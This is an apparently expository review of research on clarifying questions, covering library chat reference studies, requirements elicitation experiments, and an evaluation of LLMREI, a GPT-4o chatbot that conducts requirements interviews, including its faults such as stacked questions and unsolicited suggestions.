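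In 1989, Joan Durrance proposed a different measure, which the Library Visit Study later adopted. She asked her testers, all library students, whether they would go back to the same librarian with another question, and 63% said they would. Their willingness to return was strongly related to how accurate they thought the librarian's answer was, but other things mattered too. They were most willing to return to librarians who began with an open question, but only 27% of librarians did. Most began with a statement or a closed question.

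Willingness to return reflects things that a test of facts leaves out, such as whether the librarian listened. It can also be measured for requests that have no single correct answer. But people can be willing to return to a librarian who has misinformed them. Rettig describes a 1973 test at the University of Minnesota in which testers got incorrect answers 40% of the time, yet 90% of them said they would use the service again. Childers cites a 1987 study in which the library gave correct answers 75% of the time, while testers were satisfied in 90% of cases and willing to recommend the library in 97%.

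## Two studies of chat reference transcripts

Chat is the part of library reference work that most resembles a conversation with an AI assistant. The user and librarian exchange typed messages, neither can see the other, and the user can leave at any moment by closing a window. Chat services also keep transcripts, so researchers can study what ordinary users and librarians wrote without sending in testers or relying on participants' memory.

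Two teams each studied several hundred chat reference transcripts. One concluded that clarifying questions make answers more accurate. The other found that users who were asked such questions were more often dissatisfied. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than it looks, so together the studies only weakly suggest that librarians must sometimes annoy people to serve them well.

### What librarians asked, and when

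*Seeking Synchronicity* (Connaway and Radford, 2011) summarises the larger study for practitioners. The study used transcripts from QuestionPoint, a chat service shared by more than a thousand libraries around the world. The researchers drew a random sample of 850 sessions from the 651,687 held between July 2004 and October 2006. They excluded 258 that gave no opportunity to clarify, for example because the connection failed or the user never asked anything. The remaining 592 included the chat about "diving" classes.

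Librarians asked at least one clarifying question, however slight, in 74% of these 592 chats. Studies of face-to-face reference had found rates of 45 to 60%, but the researchers warned against a direct comparison because most of those studies used small numbers of observers posing as users.

Of the librarians who clarified, 45% asked for more information about the topic, as in "Is there a specific animal that you're researching?", and 31% asked about the user's background or circumstances, such as their school year or when a paper was due. A fifth asked where the user had already searched, and a fifth repeated the request back to check that they had understood it. Fewer asked how much detail the user needed or what type of source they wanted.

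About 67% of the librarians' 854 questions were closed. The researchers saw this as a weakness, especially early in a chat, but they did not record how many of the closed questions came before the search. A closed question such as "Is this the type of website you're looking for?" is sensible once the librarian has found a website. The researchers also did not compare the accuracy of answers that followed open and closed questions, so the 67% figure does not show that closed questions did harm.

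The coders sometimes struggled to tell the two kinds apart. One librarian typed "Can I ask what grade level this is for", explaining that the material should be neither too technical nor too easy. The user replied "Ok". The librarian wanted to know the grade, but the user read the message as a request for permission.

Librarians did more than half of their clarifying before they searched. Users volunteered details in 23% of the chats, mostly during the search. The researchers suggest that some users had noticed the librarian was on the wrong track, or had received a web page that didn't answer their question. In one example from Radford and Connaway's coding guide, a librarian asked whether the user meant the John Stevens who was chief engineer of the Panama Canal. The user wanted John Stevens III, the "father of American Railroads", and may not have known about the other John Stevens until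 the librarian mentioned him. A librarian who asks everything at the start and then searches in silence gives users little chance to make this kind of correction.

### Reworking the accuracy figures

The researchers tested whether clarification improved accuracy on factual questions, whose answers they could check quickly, usually in a single authoritative source. They identified 180 such questions and were able to use 134. Librarians answered 98 of the 134 correctly. They had clarified 72 of those 98 (73%) and had not clarified another 21 (21%). The coders judged that the remaining five needed no clarification. Connaway and Radford compare the 73% with the 21% and conclude that asking questions "definitely boosts accuracy".

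The comparison does not support this conclusion, because both percentages are shares of the correct answers. Librarians asked clarifying questions about most of the 134 requests, so most correct answers would have followed one even if the questions had been useless. Most of the wrong answers, 24 out of 36, also followed a clarifying question. A fairer test is to compare how often librarians were right when they asked with how often they were right when they did not.

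| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian clarified | 72 | 24 | 75% |
| Librarian did not clarify | 26 | 12 | 68% |
| All factual questions | 98 | 36 | 73% |

The gap is about seven percentage points. If clarification had made no difference, about 70 of the 98 correct answers would still have followed a clarifying question, and 72 did. Only 38 questions went unclarified, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

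The 12 in the table come from subtraction, because the researchers do not describe those cases directly. The table assumes that librarians clarified none of them, which is the assumption most favourable to asking. If librarians did clarify some, the gap shrinks or reverses. Leaving out the five questions that needed no clarification lowers the unclarified score to 21 out of 33 (64%) and widens the gap to 11 points, which chance could still explain.

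The 46 factual questions that the researchers could not use may matter more. *Not Dead Yet!* (Radford and Connaway, 2013) reports that 141 factual answers from the 2004–2006 chats, or 78%, were correct and complete. That implies a total of about 180 answers, which matches the number of factual questions originally identified. If both counts cover the same questions and judge the answers similarly, 43 of the 46 unused questions were answered correctly. The published totals do not show whether librarians asked clarifying questions before answering those 46. If they answered most of them without asking, librarians would have been right more often when they did not ask.

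Clarifying questions may still be useful despite these results, because librarians are more likely to ask them when a request is unclear, and unclear requests are harder to answer. A librarian who answers 75% of the harder requests correctly after asking might have answered far fewer correctly without asking. Factual questions also tend to need less clarification than requests for help with a research paper. The Maryland training remains better evidence that asking helps.

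The researchers recommended clarification for almost all chat questions, and their coders judged that only 4% of the 592 chats needed none. That is far below the share of requests that earlier writers thought librarians could take literally. The coders also seem to have been quick to judge that a question needed clarification, since librarians correctly answered 21 factual questions without the clarification the coders thought necessary.

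Mawhinney and Hervieux later repeated the accuracy claim in *Dissonance between Perceptions and Use of Virtual Reference Methods*, citing research showing that clarification "considerably improves accuracy". They also report that it makes users less satisfied.

### Clarification and dissatisfied users

The finding about satisfaction comes from Ask a Librarian, a chat service shared by university libraries in Ontario. Logan and colleagues studied what library staff do in chats that leave users unhappy. The service handled 9,424 chats between June and December 2016, and 1,395 of the users completed a survey at the end. In 217 of these surveys, at least one answer about the service was neutral or negative. The researchers took all 217 of those chats and 256 chosen at random from those with only positive ratings, for a total of 473.

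The researchers checked each transcript for 13 behaviours. Eleven had a statistically significant link with dissatisfaction when considered one at a time. The researchers then put those eleven into a logistic regression, which estimates how each behaviour is related to the odds of a neutral or negative rating when the others are held constant. Six remained significant. The last column of the table is calculated from the published coefficients.

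| Behaviour | Coefficient | Odds of dissatisfaction multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring the user to another staff member | 1.031 | 2.8 |
| Asking a clarifying question | 0.679 | 2.0 |
| Referring the user elsewhere | 0.528 | 1.7 |
| Showing interest or empathy | −0.689 | 0.50 |
| Ending the chat by mutual agreement | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| Keeping a professional tone | −1.287 | 0.28 |

Users who were asked at least one clarifying question therefore had about twice the odds of being dissatisfied, which is not quite twice the risk. If 10 in every 100 users who were asked no clarifying questions left dissatisfied, doubled odds would mean about 18 in every 100 of those who were asked at least one. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with an odds multiplier from about 1.3 to 3. The whole model classified 68.5% of the chats correctly, compared with 54% for guessing "satisfied"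 every time.

The result seems to contradict the Library Visit Study, in which students were unhappy when librarians skipped the interview. Logan and colleagues point out that those students were training to be librarians and may have judged the service by what they knew of the reference interview, a standard most users don't have in mind.

The researchers suggest that ordinary users might dislike the questions because they want to be understood but don't want to spend time explaining themselves, which is harder to do in writing. The delay may also bother them, since transfers and referrals postpone the answer too, and both were associated with dissatisfaction. Being told "no" had no significant effect in the regression, perhaps because a user who knows that the library doesn't have an article can immediately look for it elsewhere.

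Users may also come to chat expecting a quick exchange. Mawhinney and Hervieux interviewed 14 users of the online reference services at McGill University in Montreal. These users tended to see chat as a place for basic questions. But the researchers also graded transcripts by the effort and expertise each question required, and found that chat questions were more complex than those sent by email or text message. A user who thinks a question is simple may be irritated when the librarian treats it as complicated, even if the librarian is right.

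It is less clear how impatient chat users are. Connaway and Radford found that 42% of the 76 chat users they interviewed by telephone were willing to wait for a subject specialist. In one chapter they take this as a sign that users value expertise, and in another as a sign that users put convenience first. Some users also complained that librarians asked them too few questions. One user with a question about comparative religion said the librarian "did not take the time to ask me the questions".

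A simpler explanation is that hard requests lead to both more questions and more disappointment. Someone who needs sources on an obscure topic may have to answer several questions and still leave with nothing useful, while someone who asks when the library closes gets an answer at once. Clarifying questions would then be correlated with dissatisfaction even if every question had improved the answer. Logan and colleagues acknowledge that their model left out possible confounding variables. It included referrals and being told "no", which probably account for some of the hard cases, but it did not include the difficulty of the request itself.

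The researchers also recorded only whether the librarian had asked at least one clarifying question, so one well-chosen question counted the same as six tedious ones. In the survey comments, one user complained that the librarian "didn't really understand what I wanted" despite having been given enough information. The researchers took this as a comment about clarification, but the user may have been objecting to a poor question or to an answer that missed the point. Librarians usually confirmed a request by restating it or asking a closed question about it, which the user can usually answer with just "yes". Confirming had no significant link with dissatisfaction, but the result was close enough to significance (p = 0.09) that it does not rule one out.

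The survey also missed some of the users who were probably least happy. It did not appear for anyone who closed the browser window without ending the chat, as an exasperated user might well do. Those who completed it rated how they felt at that moment, before they had tried to use the answer. In *Comparison of Librarian and Patron Ratings of Synchronous Chat Interactions*, Owens found that librarians who rated the same transcripts without seeing the users' scores disagreed with users about which chats had gone well.

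Logan and colleagues describe clarifying questions as unavoidable, because librarians need them to understand what the user wants, and they do not advise librarians to ask fewer. That is reasonable, but their study could not test it because they did not grade the answers for accuracy. The QuestionPoint researchers graded answers but had no satisfaction ratings, so neither team could tell whether the users who disliked being questioned got better answers because of it.

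### Questions asked for someone else

Anyone who asks a clarifying question also assumes that the user knows the answer, but many library users are asking for someone else. Gross (2001), in *Imposed information seeking in public libraries and school library media centers*, calls a question asked for someone else an imposed query. One person, the imposer, thinks of the question and gives it to another, the agent, who takes it to the library. A question that comes from the user's own life is self-generated.

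Imposed queries made up 26% of the 592 QuestionPoint chats, and nearly all of them were school assignments. Another 29% were self-generated. In the remaining 46%, the coders could not tell where the question came from, because the librarian had not asked and the user had not said. Almost half the queries of known origin were imposed.

Gross reports a similar share at the reference desks of thirteen public libraries in California, where 25% of the 1,107 adults who returned a questionnaire were looking for information for someone else. Of these queries, 35% came from the adults' own children, more than from spouses, instructors or employers. The survey left out 677 users because they were under age. Many of them probably had school assignments, so the share among all users was likely higher.

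In elementary school libraries, imposed queries accounted for 32 to 43% of loans. The youngest children borrowed almost entirely for themselves, but in the upper grades self-generated queries accounted for 50 to 62.5%.

Someone asking an imposed query may be unable to clarify it because the imposer never explained it. One chat user in Radford and Connaway's coding guide needed sources for a poster on how Egyptian pyramids evolved, including "at least 1 book". If a librarian asked what the book should add to the websites, the student might know only that the assignment required one. Gross points out that teachers also tend to know the answer to their own question already and want to see whether the student's response matches it. The student can't tell the librarian what would satisfy the teacher if the teacher hasn't said.

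The problem gets worse when a parent asks for help with a child's assignment, which Gross calls a double imposed query, because the parent may have only the child's version of what the teacher said. People also pass on questions at work. Another user in the coding guide worked for a political science professor who needed information from a directory of magazines. The user could name the directory but might not have known what the professor wanted to do with the information, much like the researcher whom Taylor's vice president sent to the library.

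Asking these users a neutral question about use will not reveal much. It seems more promising to ask for the exact wording of the assignment, or whether they can check with the person who set it. The satisfaction check is also less reliable, because the user may think an answer is fine and find out a week later that the imposer does not.

Connaway and Radford advise librarians to find out where every query comes from, but to be careful how they ask. "Is this a homework assignment?" can put users off, so they suggest the gentler approach of asking what the user will do with the information. They also report that users have logged off abruptly when asked "Have you already checked the online catalog?", perhaps out of shame at having missed an obvious step. Librarians can get much the same information by asking "Have you had a chance to get started?", which doesn't imply that the user should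 have done more. If wording has this much effect, some of the dissatisfaction in Ontario may have come from how librarians worded their questions.

### Asking at the right stage

In a 2025 *Library Trends* article, listed in the bibliography dblp as *AI on the Shoulders of Giants*, Benhur Ravuri and Marcia Mardis propose using Carol Kuhlthau's older theory of how people search for information to improve the support that AI gives them. Kuhlthau described stages in which people's thoughts and feelings change as they work on a topic. They often become less certain once they start exploring it, and more confident after they settle on a focus.

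If Kuhlthau is right, the same clarifying question can be easy or impossible to answer depending on when it is asked. A student who received an assignment that morning may not know whether they need a summary or a detailed history, but might be able to say after reading two articles. This could be another reason QuestionPoint users offered details mostly once the search was under way. Asking users where they have already looked is one way to find out how far they have got. An AI assistant could ask this before it asks for details, but librarians' transcripts cannot show whether doing so would improve its answers.

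## Experiments on what makes a requirements interview succeed

Studies of library chats could seldom show how much of a user's need the librarian had missed, because nobody had a complete record of that need. In experiments on requirements interviews, researchers decide in advance what a software client needs, have somebody play the client, and count how many of those needs an analyst finds. They have used this method to test some common beliefs about software projects, including the belief that experienced analysts interview better.

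### Missing requirements and failed projects

For *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) asked 228 companies in ten countries to choose their five most serious problems in requirements work from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, chosen by 109 companies (48%), 43 of which called them a major cause of project failure. Only 76 companies chose goals and requirements that kept changing, but 39 of those companies blamed a project failure on the changes. Companies said that missing requirements led most often to late delivery, rework on finished software and poor quality.

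The survey, called NaPiRE, relied on one respondent per company to judge why projects had failed. The two explanations respondents gave most often for missing requirements were that their own requirements staff were poorly qualified or inexperienced, even though it might have been more convenient to blame the client for leaving something out. If they are right about inexperience, more experienced analysts should find more of what a client needs.

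### Years of experience

Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, tested this in 12 small studies between 2007 and 2015, with 124 participants in total. Most were master's students in Madrid, many of whom had already worked in computing, and 21 were attendees at a requirements conference. Participants interviewed a researcher who played the client, either alone for up to 30 minutes or in a group for up to an hour. They then had up to 90 minutes to write down what they had learned. The researchers had a list of just over 50 items, and a participant's score was the share of those items that appeared in the write-up.

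For 88 participants, the client wanted a control system for a battery recycling plant, which few of them would have known anything about. For the other 36, the client wanted a text messaging service. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, associated with each extra year of one kind of experience, holding the other kinds constant.

| One more year of | Unfamiliar field (69 people) | Familiar field (29 people) |
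|---|---|---|
| Interviewing clients | +0.5 | +4.4 |
| Requirements work | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Software development | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Professional work in general | −0.5 | −2.6 |

In the unfamiliar field, none of the effects was distinguishable from zero, and all four kinds of experience together explained 2% of the variation in scores. In the familiar field, the evidence for an effect of interviewing experience is weaker than the researchers suggest when they call it strong and positive. Chance alone would produce an effect this large about 8% of the time, and only seven of the people who interviewed the messaging client had more than a year of interviewing experience, including one with five years or more.

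The researchers also noticed that people with long experience in requirements work rarely did very badly, and they drew a line by hand on their charts to show the lowest scores rising with experience. But the studies had far fewer experienced people than beginners, so there were fewer chances for an experienced person to score badly.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In 2004, Pitts and Browne tested 54 professional analysts with an average of 11 years' experience. The correlation between years of experience and the number of requirements found was only 0.075. Because the participants were professionals, the use of students can't explain this result. However, all of them had at least two years' experience, so the experiment could not show what analysts learn in their first two years.

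Analysts may learn so little from experience because they seldom find out what they missed. A client who never mentioned a requirement will not point out afterwards that the analyst failed to ask about it, and by the time someone is disappointed with the software, the analyst may be on another project. Aranda and colleagues suggest that a lack of feedback and specialised training keeps analysts from improving further. The librarians in Maryland, who did improve, had coaches watching them at the desk.

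### Knowledge of the client's field

An analyst who knows the client's field can skip elementary questions and spot misunderstandings quickly, but may also assume things the client never said, as the scuba-diving librarian did. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo compared the two effects in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* by having the same students interview clients in familiar and unfamiliar fields.

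Fourteen master's students took part in September 2012, at the start of a course on requirements. Each held one interview about text messaging and one about battery recycling. Thirteen of them returned in January, after 40 hours of teaching, for interviews about university enrolment, which they knew, and stock trading, which the researchers expected to be unfamiliar. Two people played the clients throughout. They answered every question as fully as they could but volunteered nothing else. The table gives the students' average scores.

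| | Familiar field | Unfamiliar field |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course, client A (in English) | 28% | 25% |
| Before the course, client B (in Spanish) | 48% | 51% |
| After the course, client A (in English) | 46% | 40% |
| After the course, client B (in Spanish) | 85% | 62% |

Neither round on its own showed a significant effect of knowing the field. When the researchers combined the two rounds, knowing the field added 7.3 percentage points. Having taken the course added 20.9 points, and interviewing client B instead of client A added 26.7.

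The largest effect, the 26.7-point difference between the clients, is the hardest to interpret because the interviews were in different languages. Client B spoke Spanish with native speakers, while client A spoke English, a second language for him and all but one of his interviewers. The difference could reflect how forthcoming the two clients were, how well clients and interviewers understood each other, or both. The effect of the course is also uncertain, because there was no untrained group for comparison. By January the students had already practised on two clients, and the interviews covered different fields. One of the researchers also taught on the course and played client A. Even so, the gain was 21 points, so training could still have helped a good deal.

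The scoring may have made students who knew the field look better than they were. It credited any correct item in the report, even if the student had supplied it from memory, and it did not penalise wrong assumptions. A master's student has enrolled at a university at least once and could write down much of what an enrolment system does without asking the client. In a real project, some of those guesses would be wrong for that particular university and would harm the client.

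Hadar and colleagues studied the questions that 58 final-year undergraduates asked in interviews. Students who knew the field asked slightly more specific questions. Aranda and colleagues, who reviewed the experiment, report that some knowledgeable students did worse than they should have because they were overconfident or short of time and skipped questions whose answers seemed obvious.

Niknafs (2014), in *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, concluded almost the opposite, that a team does better when one member has a computing background and knows nothing about the client's field. The evidence for this was inconclusive, since across 40 teams of three, the mix of knowledgeable and ignorant members made no significant difference to the number of ideas they produced. The two findings could both be right, because these teams were brainstorming,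 where an outsider's odd suggestion can be useful, whereas an interviewer has to understand what a client is saying.

This evidence comes largely from students. The Madrid experiments had about seven students with each client, and the 14 students from 2012 also seem to appear in the larger study of experience, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Students suit an experiment on knowledge fairly well, because they have similar backgrounds and the researchers can predict what they know, but they are much less suitable for measuring what a long career teaches.

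### Stopping too soon

Interviews were also shorter when students knew the field, averaging about 24 minutes compared with 30 when they didn't. Knowledgeable students may have needed less time to understand the answers, or they may have assumed more and asked less.

In the larger study of experience, most students ended the interview before their time ran out, although their average scores for identifying what the client needed were below 50%. Students who interviewed for longer did not score higher, and neither did those who held a second interview. Most said they would have held more interviews if they could, so they did not believe they knew everything. They seem to have stopped because they had run out of questions. Some of what they missed may have come up in the interview but been left out of the written report.

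Pitts and Browne designed their 2004 experiment around the problem of requirements interviews ending too soon. Analysts can't know how many requirements remain undiscovered, so they have to judge for themselves when they have enough information to go on. Clients also stop too soon. When they can't think of anything more to say, they may assume there is nothing more.

Prepared prompts are one remedy. Browne and Rogich (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, compared three sets of questions for eliciting users' requirements for an online grocery shop. The first set consisted of plain "who", "what", "when", "where", "how" and "why" questions, and the second came from a theory of how people organise knowledge. The researchers wrote the third to counter the mental shortcuts that make people stop early, for example by having users imagine a scenario or argue against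 what they had just said. A prompt of this kind might ask the user to describe an order that goes wrong. Users gave more requirements in response to the third set than to either of the others.

Two later researchers compared the new prompts with the plain questions. In *User Requirements Elicitation*, Snell-Siddle (2002) interviewed staff at a college in New Zealand about a personnel records system. The new prompts again produced more requirements, and the difference was significant for requirements about the information the system should hold. In *Effect of Prompting Techniques and Learning Styles on Requirements Elicitation*, Jan (2016) gave 97 students in North Dakota the questions as written questionnaires. The new prompts produced more requirements, and more kinds of them. Snell-Siddle had expected no difference in the range of requirements, based on the 2001 results.

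The main result was the same for three systems, with different people and in both speech and writing, which is fairly convincing evidence that the prompts keep users talking. It is less clear that the prompts reveal what users need, because the researchers counted and sorted what people said without a prepared list of real needs to compare it with. A user imagining a grocery website can easily think of ten more features that nobody needs. The plain questions were also a weak comparison, since a competent analyst is unlikely to conduct a whole interview with only "who", "what" and "when" questions.

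### Interviews and other techniques

Analysts can also learn what clients need without holding an ordinary interview. In card sorting, clients sort cards labeled with concepts into groups, which shows how they think the concepts are related. In thinking aloud, they describe their thoughts while doing a task. Davis and colleagues reviewed 26 empirical studies of such techniques in 2006. Structured interviews, in which the analyst prepares the questions beforehand, appeared to be among the most effective techniques, while card sorting and thinking aloud seemed less effective. The studies had not established that showing clients diagrams or similar representations helps, though showing them a working prototype may. Many of these findings came from a few experiments that nobody had repeated.

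An experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru suggests that preparation can make up for inexperience. Thirty postgraduate students and professionals tried to find out the rules that an expert used to make decisions. Students with structured interviews found more rules than professionals with unstructured ones. They also did better than students with unstructured interviews, so the structure seems to have made the difference. In another experiment, with 20 participants, Marakas and Elam likewise found that a partly structured interview worked better than an unstructured one for both students and professionals. These groups were small, but the results fit the evidence on prompts, which, like structured interviews, supply questions that the analyst might not have thought of.

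A later survey led by Dieste concluded that neither interviewing experience nor experience in the client's field affects how many ideas an interview produces. This conflicts with the 7.3-point effect of knowledge in the Madrid experiment. The effect may be too small for most of these experiments to detect. Even in Madrid, it was statistically significant only when the researchers combined both rounds.

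A fixed list of questions can keep an analyst from forgetting whole topics, but it can also keep them from following up on something unexpected. Another option is to help the client remember. The cognitive interview, which psychologists developed for questioning witnesses to crimes, helps people recall an event by having them return to it in their minds. Moody, Blanton and Cheney, in *A Theoretically Grounded Approach to Assist Memory Recall During Information Requirements Determination*, tested it with reference librarians as the interviewees and found it more effective and more efficient than a standard requirements interview.

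### Tacit knowledge and ambiguity

Better recall does not help clients describe their tacit knowledge, which they use without noticing it or being able to put it into words easily. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, point out that experts may become less aware of how they do their work as they get better at it. The person who knows a job best may therefore leave out the most when describing it.

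Ambiguity can reveal some of this knowledge. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) identified four types of ambiguity in requirements interviews, which Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang list in *LLMREI* (2025). Suppose the owner of a bicycle hire shop asks for a screen showing which bikes are free.

- General ambiguity: the analyst cannot work out what the owner means. This might happen if the owner added that "the summer ones go by the board", which makes sense only to someone who has seen the board.
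- Multiple understandings: the analyst sees more than one plausible meaning. A free bike could be one that is in the shop now, or one that nobody has booked for the rest of the day.
- Incorrect disambiguation: the analyst settles on one meaning, and it is the wrong one.
- Correct disambiguation: the analyst settles on the right meaning.

An analyst who notices the two meanings of "free" will ask which one the owner wants. The owner might reply that a free bike is one with no booking, apart from the two that staff always keep back for regular customers. Everyone in the shop knows about those two bikes, so the owner had not thought to mention them, and a request for "all your requirements" would not have brought them up.

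An analyst who correctly guesses that "free" means "not booked" may never hear about the regular customers. So asking can be worthwhile even when the analyst is fairly sure of the answer.

Incorrect disambiguation is more dangerous because it feels the same as understanding. An analyst who takes "free" to mean "in the shop now" has no doubts and so doesn't ask. The owner may then talk about free bikes for half an hour without contradicting the mistake. If the analyst checks by asking "So the screen shows which bikes are free?", the owner will say yes, and both will become more confident.

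Asking about a concrete case is a better check than repeating the client's words. The analyst could ask what the screen should show at ten o'clock for a bike that is in the shop but booked for eleven. The two meanings give different answers, so the owner's reply will expose the mistake.

Thinking of such a case is hard during an interview. Shen and colleagues describe how interviewers have to follow a long answer while composing the next question, often in a field they do not know well. Training may help. In an experiment that Aranda and colleagues summarise, 43 students conducted a practice interview and then looked for mistakes in their own and each other's. In a second interview they did much better on faults with a clear remedy, such as failing to ask probing questions or to summarise at the end. Faults in how they behaved towards the client were harder to correct.

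### Goal questions

A client can describe a feature unambiguously and still ask for the wrong one. Goal-oriented requirements engineering deals with this by treating each requested feature as a means to a goal. The analyst asks "why" to find the goal behind the feature, and "how else" to find other ways of reaching that goal.

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner also asks for a daily email listing every bike returned late. The chain might run as follows.

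1. The requested feature is a daily email about late bikes.
2. Asked why, the owner says that staff need to phone whoever has booked a late bike next.
3. Asked why again, the owner says that customers have been arriving to find that their bike is still out.
4. The goal is that everyone who has booked a bike gets one on time.
5. Asked how else the shop could achieve this, the owner and the analyst think of leaving a gap between bookings, keeping a spare bike, or having the system alert the next customer as soon as a bike is overdue.

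The chain shows that the email would not have worked, because the disappointed customers would already have been to the shop by the time a daily list arrived.

Asking "why" serves the same purpose as the motivation filter that Taylor's librarians used, and both can sound like a demand for justification. Asking "What will the list let you do?" is safer. Asking "how else" goes further than a librarian's neutral question because it invites the client to consider solutions that were not in the request. The analyst may have to suggest most of these. The owner asked for an email because email was familiar, much as Taylor's client asked for a magazine.

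The analyst also has to decide when to stop asking "why", because a goal is useful only while it rules out some designs and favours others. One more "why" might produce the answer that the shop needs satisfied customers to stay in business, which is true of every shop and doesn't help a programmer choose a design.

The experiments on prompts suggest that getting a client to say more is not enough to reveal the goal. Snell-Siddle sorted requirements into goals, processes, tasks and information and, based on Browne and Rogich's results, expected the new prompts to produce more of every kind except goals. The shop's owner could have answered many questions about the email's columns and arrival time without mentioning the customers waiting for a bike. The experiments do not show whether asking about goals improves the finished software.

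## Chatbots that conduct requirements interviews

The students in the Madrid experiments seem to have ended their interviews early because they ran out of questions. A chatbot can always produce another question, and it can interview hundreds of clients at once. Judging whether its questions are good is harder. Some researchers have checked them against a list of mistakes that teachers drew up for students.

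### The mistakes students make

In *Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues identified 34 mistakes, in seven categories, in interviews conducted by 110 master's students. The students worked in 28 groups, and each group had 15 minutes to interview a researcher who played the client. To find the mistakes, an observer took notes, the researcher commented after each interview, and two reviewers listened to the recordings.

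| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Question wording | Vague, technical, irrelevant or very long questions; asking the client for solutions |
| Omitted questions | Not asking how the business works now, which features matter most or who else to talk to; not probing |
| Order | Opening with direct questions about the system; ending without a summary |
| Communication | Listening poorly; sounding unnatural |
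| Analyst's behaviour | Seeming overconfident or passive |
| Handling of the client | Failing to build rapport; interrupting; trying to influence the client |
| Teamwork and planning | Managing time badly; leaving long pauses |

Twenty-one of the 28 groups asked vague questions, the most common mistake. One group asked "What are your expectations?", which gave the client little to go on. Nineteen groups ended the interview without summarising what they had understood, so the client had no chance to correct them.

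Making fewer of these mistakes does not necessarily produce better requirements. In a second class, Bano and colleagues studied nine groups whose final specifications had received high, average or low marks, and found no clear correlation between those marks and the groups' interview mistakes. Nine groups are too few to rule out a correlation, and the marks also depended on how well the students wrote. Still, the list measures how people conduct an interview, and researchers need a separate measure of what interviewers learn from it.

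*Learning Requirements Elicitation Interviews with Role-playing, Self-assessment and Peer-review*, by Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues, reports the experiment that Aranda and colleagues summarise, which used the list. Students watched a 37-minute lecture on the list before rating their own and each other's interviews for mistakes, and they did better in a second interview.

However, a control group that held the same two interviews with no lesson in between also improved. The trained group improved slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lesson clearly reduced only a few mistakes, such as leaving out the summary and asking the client for solutions. Practice may explain most of the other improvement.

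These results also depend on students' opinions of themselves and each other. When a tutor rated 20 of the interviews, the tutor's scores correlated only weakly with the students' (0.31). Students later rated chatbots with much the same questionnaire.

In the follow-up article *SAPEER and REVERSESAPEER* (2020), Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues added an exercise in which students play the client and an experienced analyst interviews them. The students wrote that they found it useful, but the researchers did not test whether it made them better interviewers.

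### LLMREI

Korn and colleagues built LLMREI, a chatbot that interviews clients using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They wrote two prompts for it. In the short prompt, which was three sentences long, they told the model to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", but to ask only one at a time, or two on the same topic. The long prompt added step-by-step interview guidelines.

They had also tried training an older model, GPT-3.5, on transcripts of 50 interviews by students. It lost track of the interview's purpose and once switched to another language, so they dropped it. A version trained on only the ten best interviews did better than those trained on the full set, but worse than GPT-4o with either prompt.

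Students, mostly of computer science, then held 33 typed interviews with LLMREI. Each followed a written brief to play a client who wanted software for either a hair and nail salon or a company with three ski resorts. The researchers derived 8 requirements from the salon brief and 12 from the ski brief. Afterwards, each student read another student's interview and rated it for mistakes. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 18 interviews by students in Ferrari's experiment.

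The chatbot and the human interviewers received similar ratings. The long prompt did slightly better than the short one: raters judged a mistake to be absent 64% of the time with the long prompt and 59% with the short one. Its advantage was clearest where it gave a specific instruction, such as to end with a summary. Ending with a summary was also one of the few skills that Ferrari's lesson had clearly improved, so people and models both seem to benefit from a rule that is easy to follow.

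The human interviewers may not have had that lesson. Korn and colleagues say the 18 interviews came from students who had, but Ferrari and colleagues report usable data from 16 trained students and 18 in the control group, so the comparison may have used the control group by mistake. The human interviewers also spoke to their clients over Skype for at most 15 minutes, while LLMREI's clients typed and had more time.

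With the short prompt, LLMREI elicited 60.9% of the requirements in full and another 12.8% in part. With the long prompt it elicited fewer, and two of the salon's eight requirements did not come up in any interview. The overall difference between the prompts was not significant. The long prompt, which had better ratings for mistakes, therefore elicited no more requirements than the short one, and possibly fewer. This fits what Bano and colleagues found when they compared mistakes with marks.

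Korn and colleagues did not count how many requirements the human interviewers elicited, so the 60.9% has no human baseline. Students' scores in Madrid are little help as a substitute because they varied so much with the client.

### Stacked questions, suggestions and early endings

Korn and colleagues noticed some faults that the ratings did not capture well. For example, early versions of LLMREI asked so many questions at once that clients felt overwhelmed. The students' list did not include this fault, perhaps because people rarely ask five questions at once when speaking.

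Both final prompts told the model to stop asking several questions at once, but this worked only partly. In one message to a ski resort client, the chatbot asked how many staff would use the system, what their roles were, whether different roles needed different access, and what access each should have. Stacked questions do less harm in writing than in speech because the client can reread them, but a busy client may still answer the easy ones and skip the rest.

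Suggestions are a more serious problem because the client may not notice them. Korn and colleagues classified 15% of LLMREI's questions as introducing something new when it used the short prompt, and 10% when it used the long one. For example, the chatbot asked a client whether they would like appointment reminders, loyalty programmes or a way to collect feedback. It asked another client to describe how a customer would make a booking. The client was unsure and asked for help, so the chatbot wrote out the process itself, page by page.

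The list of students' mistakes includes trying to influence the client, but the students who did this kept promoting ideas after the client disagreed, which is easy for a reviewer to spot. A chatbot's suggestion is friendly and plausible, and the client will often accept it. A salon owner who has never considered a loyalty programme loses nothing by agreeing to one during the interview, but somebody later has to build it and the staff have to run it.

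LLMREI's score for requirements does not show this problem, because it counts how many items on the researchers' list came up without subtracting features that nobody needed. An interviewer who mentions many common features will also hit more items on such a list, which may partly explain why the short prompt scored higher.

Suggestions can still be useful, since clients cannot ask for something they don't know is possible. An analyst who asks "how else" also brings in new ideas, but only after learning the client's goal. A chatbot could likewise ask what the client is trying to achieve before it offers options. It could also mark the requirements that began as its own suggestions, so someone can check them with the client later.

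Both versions of LLMREI also ended interviews quickly when a client seemed bored or short of time, skipping the summary and the question about who else to interview. Ending early is considerate, but it leaves the analyst with an incomplete account that may look finished. A human interviewer could suggest continuing another day. A rater using the students' list would mark the missing summary as a mistake but could not record that the chatbot had ended the interview too readily.

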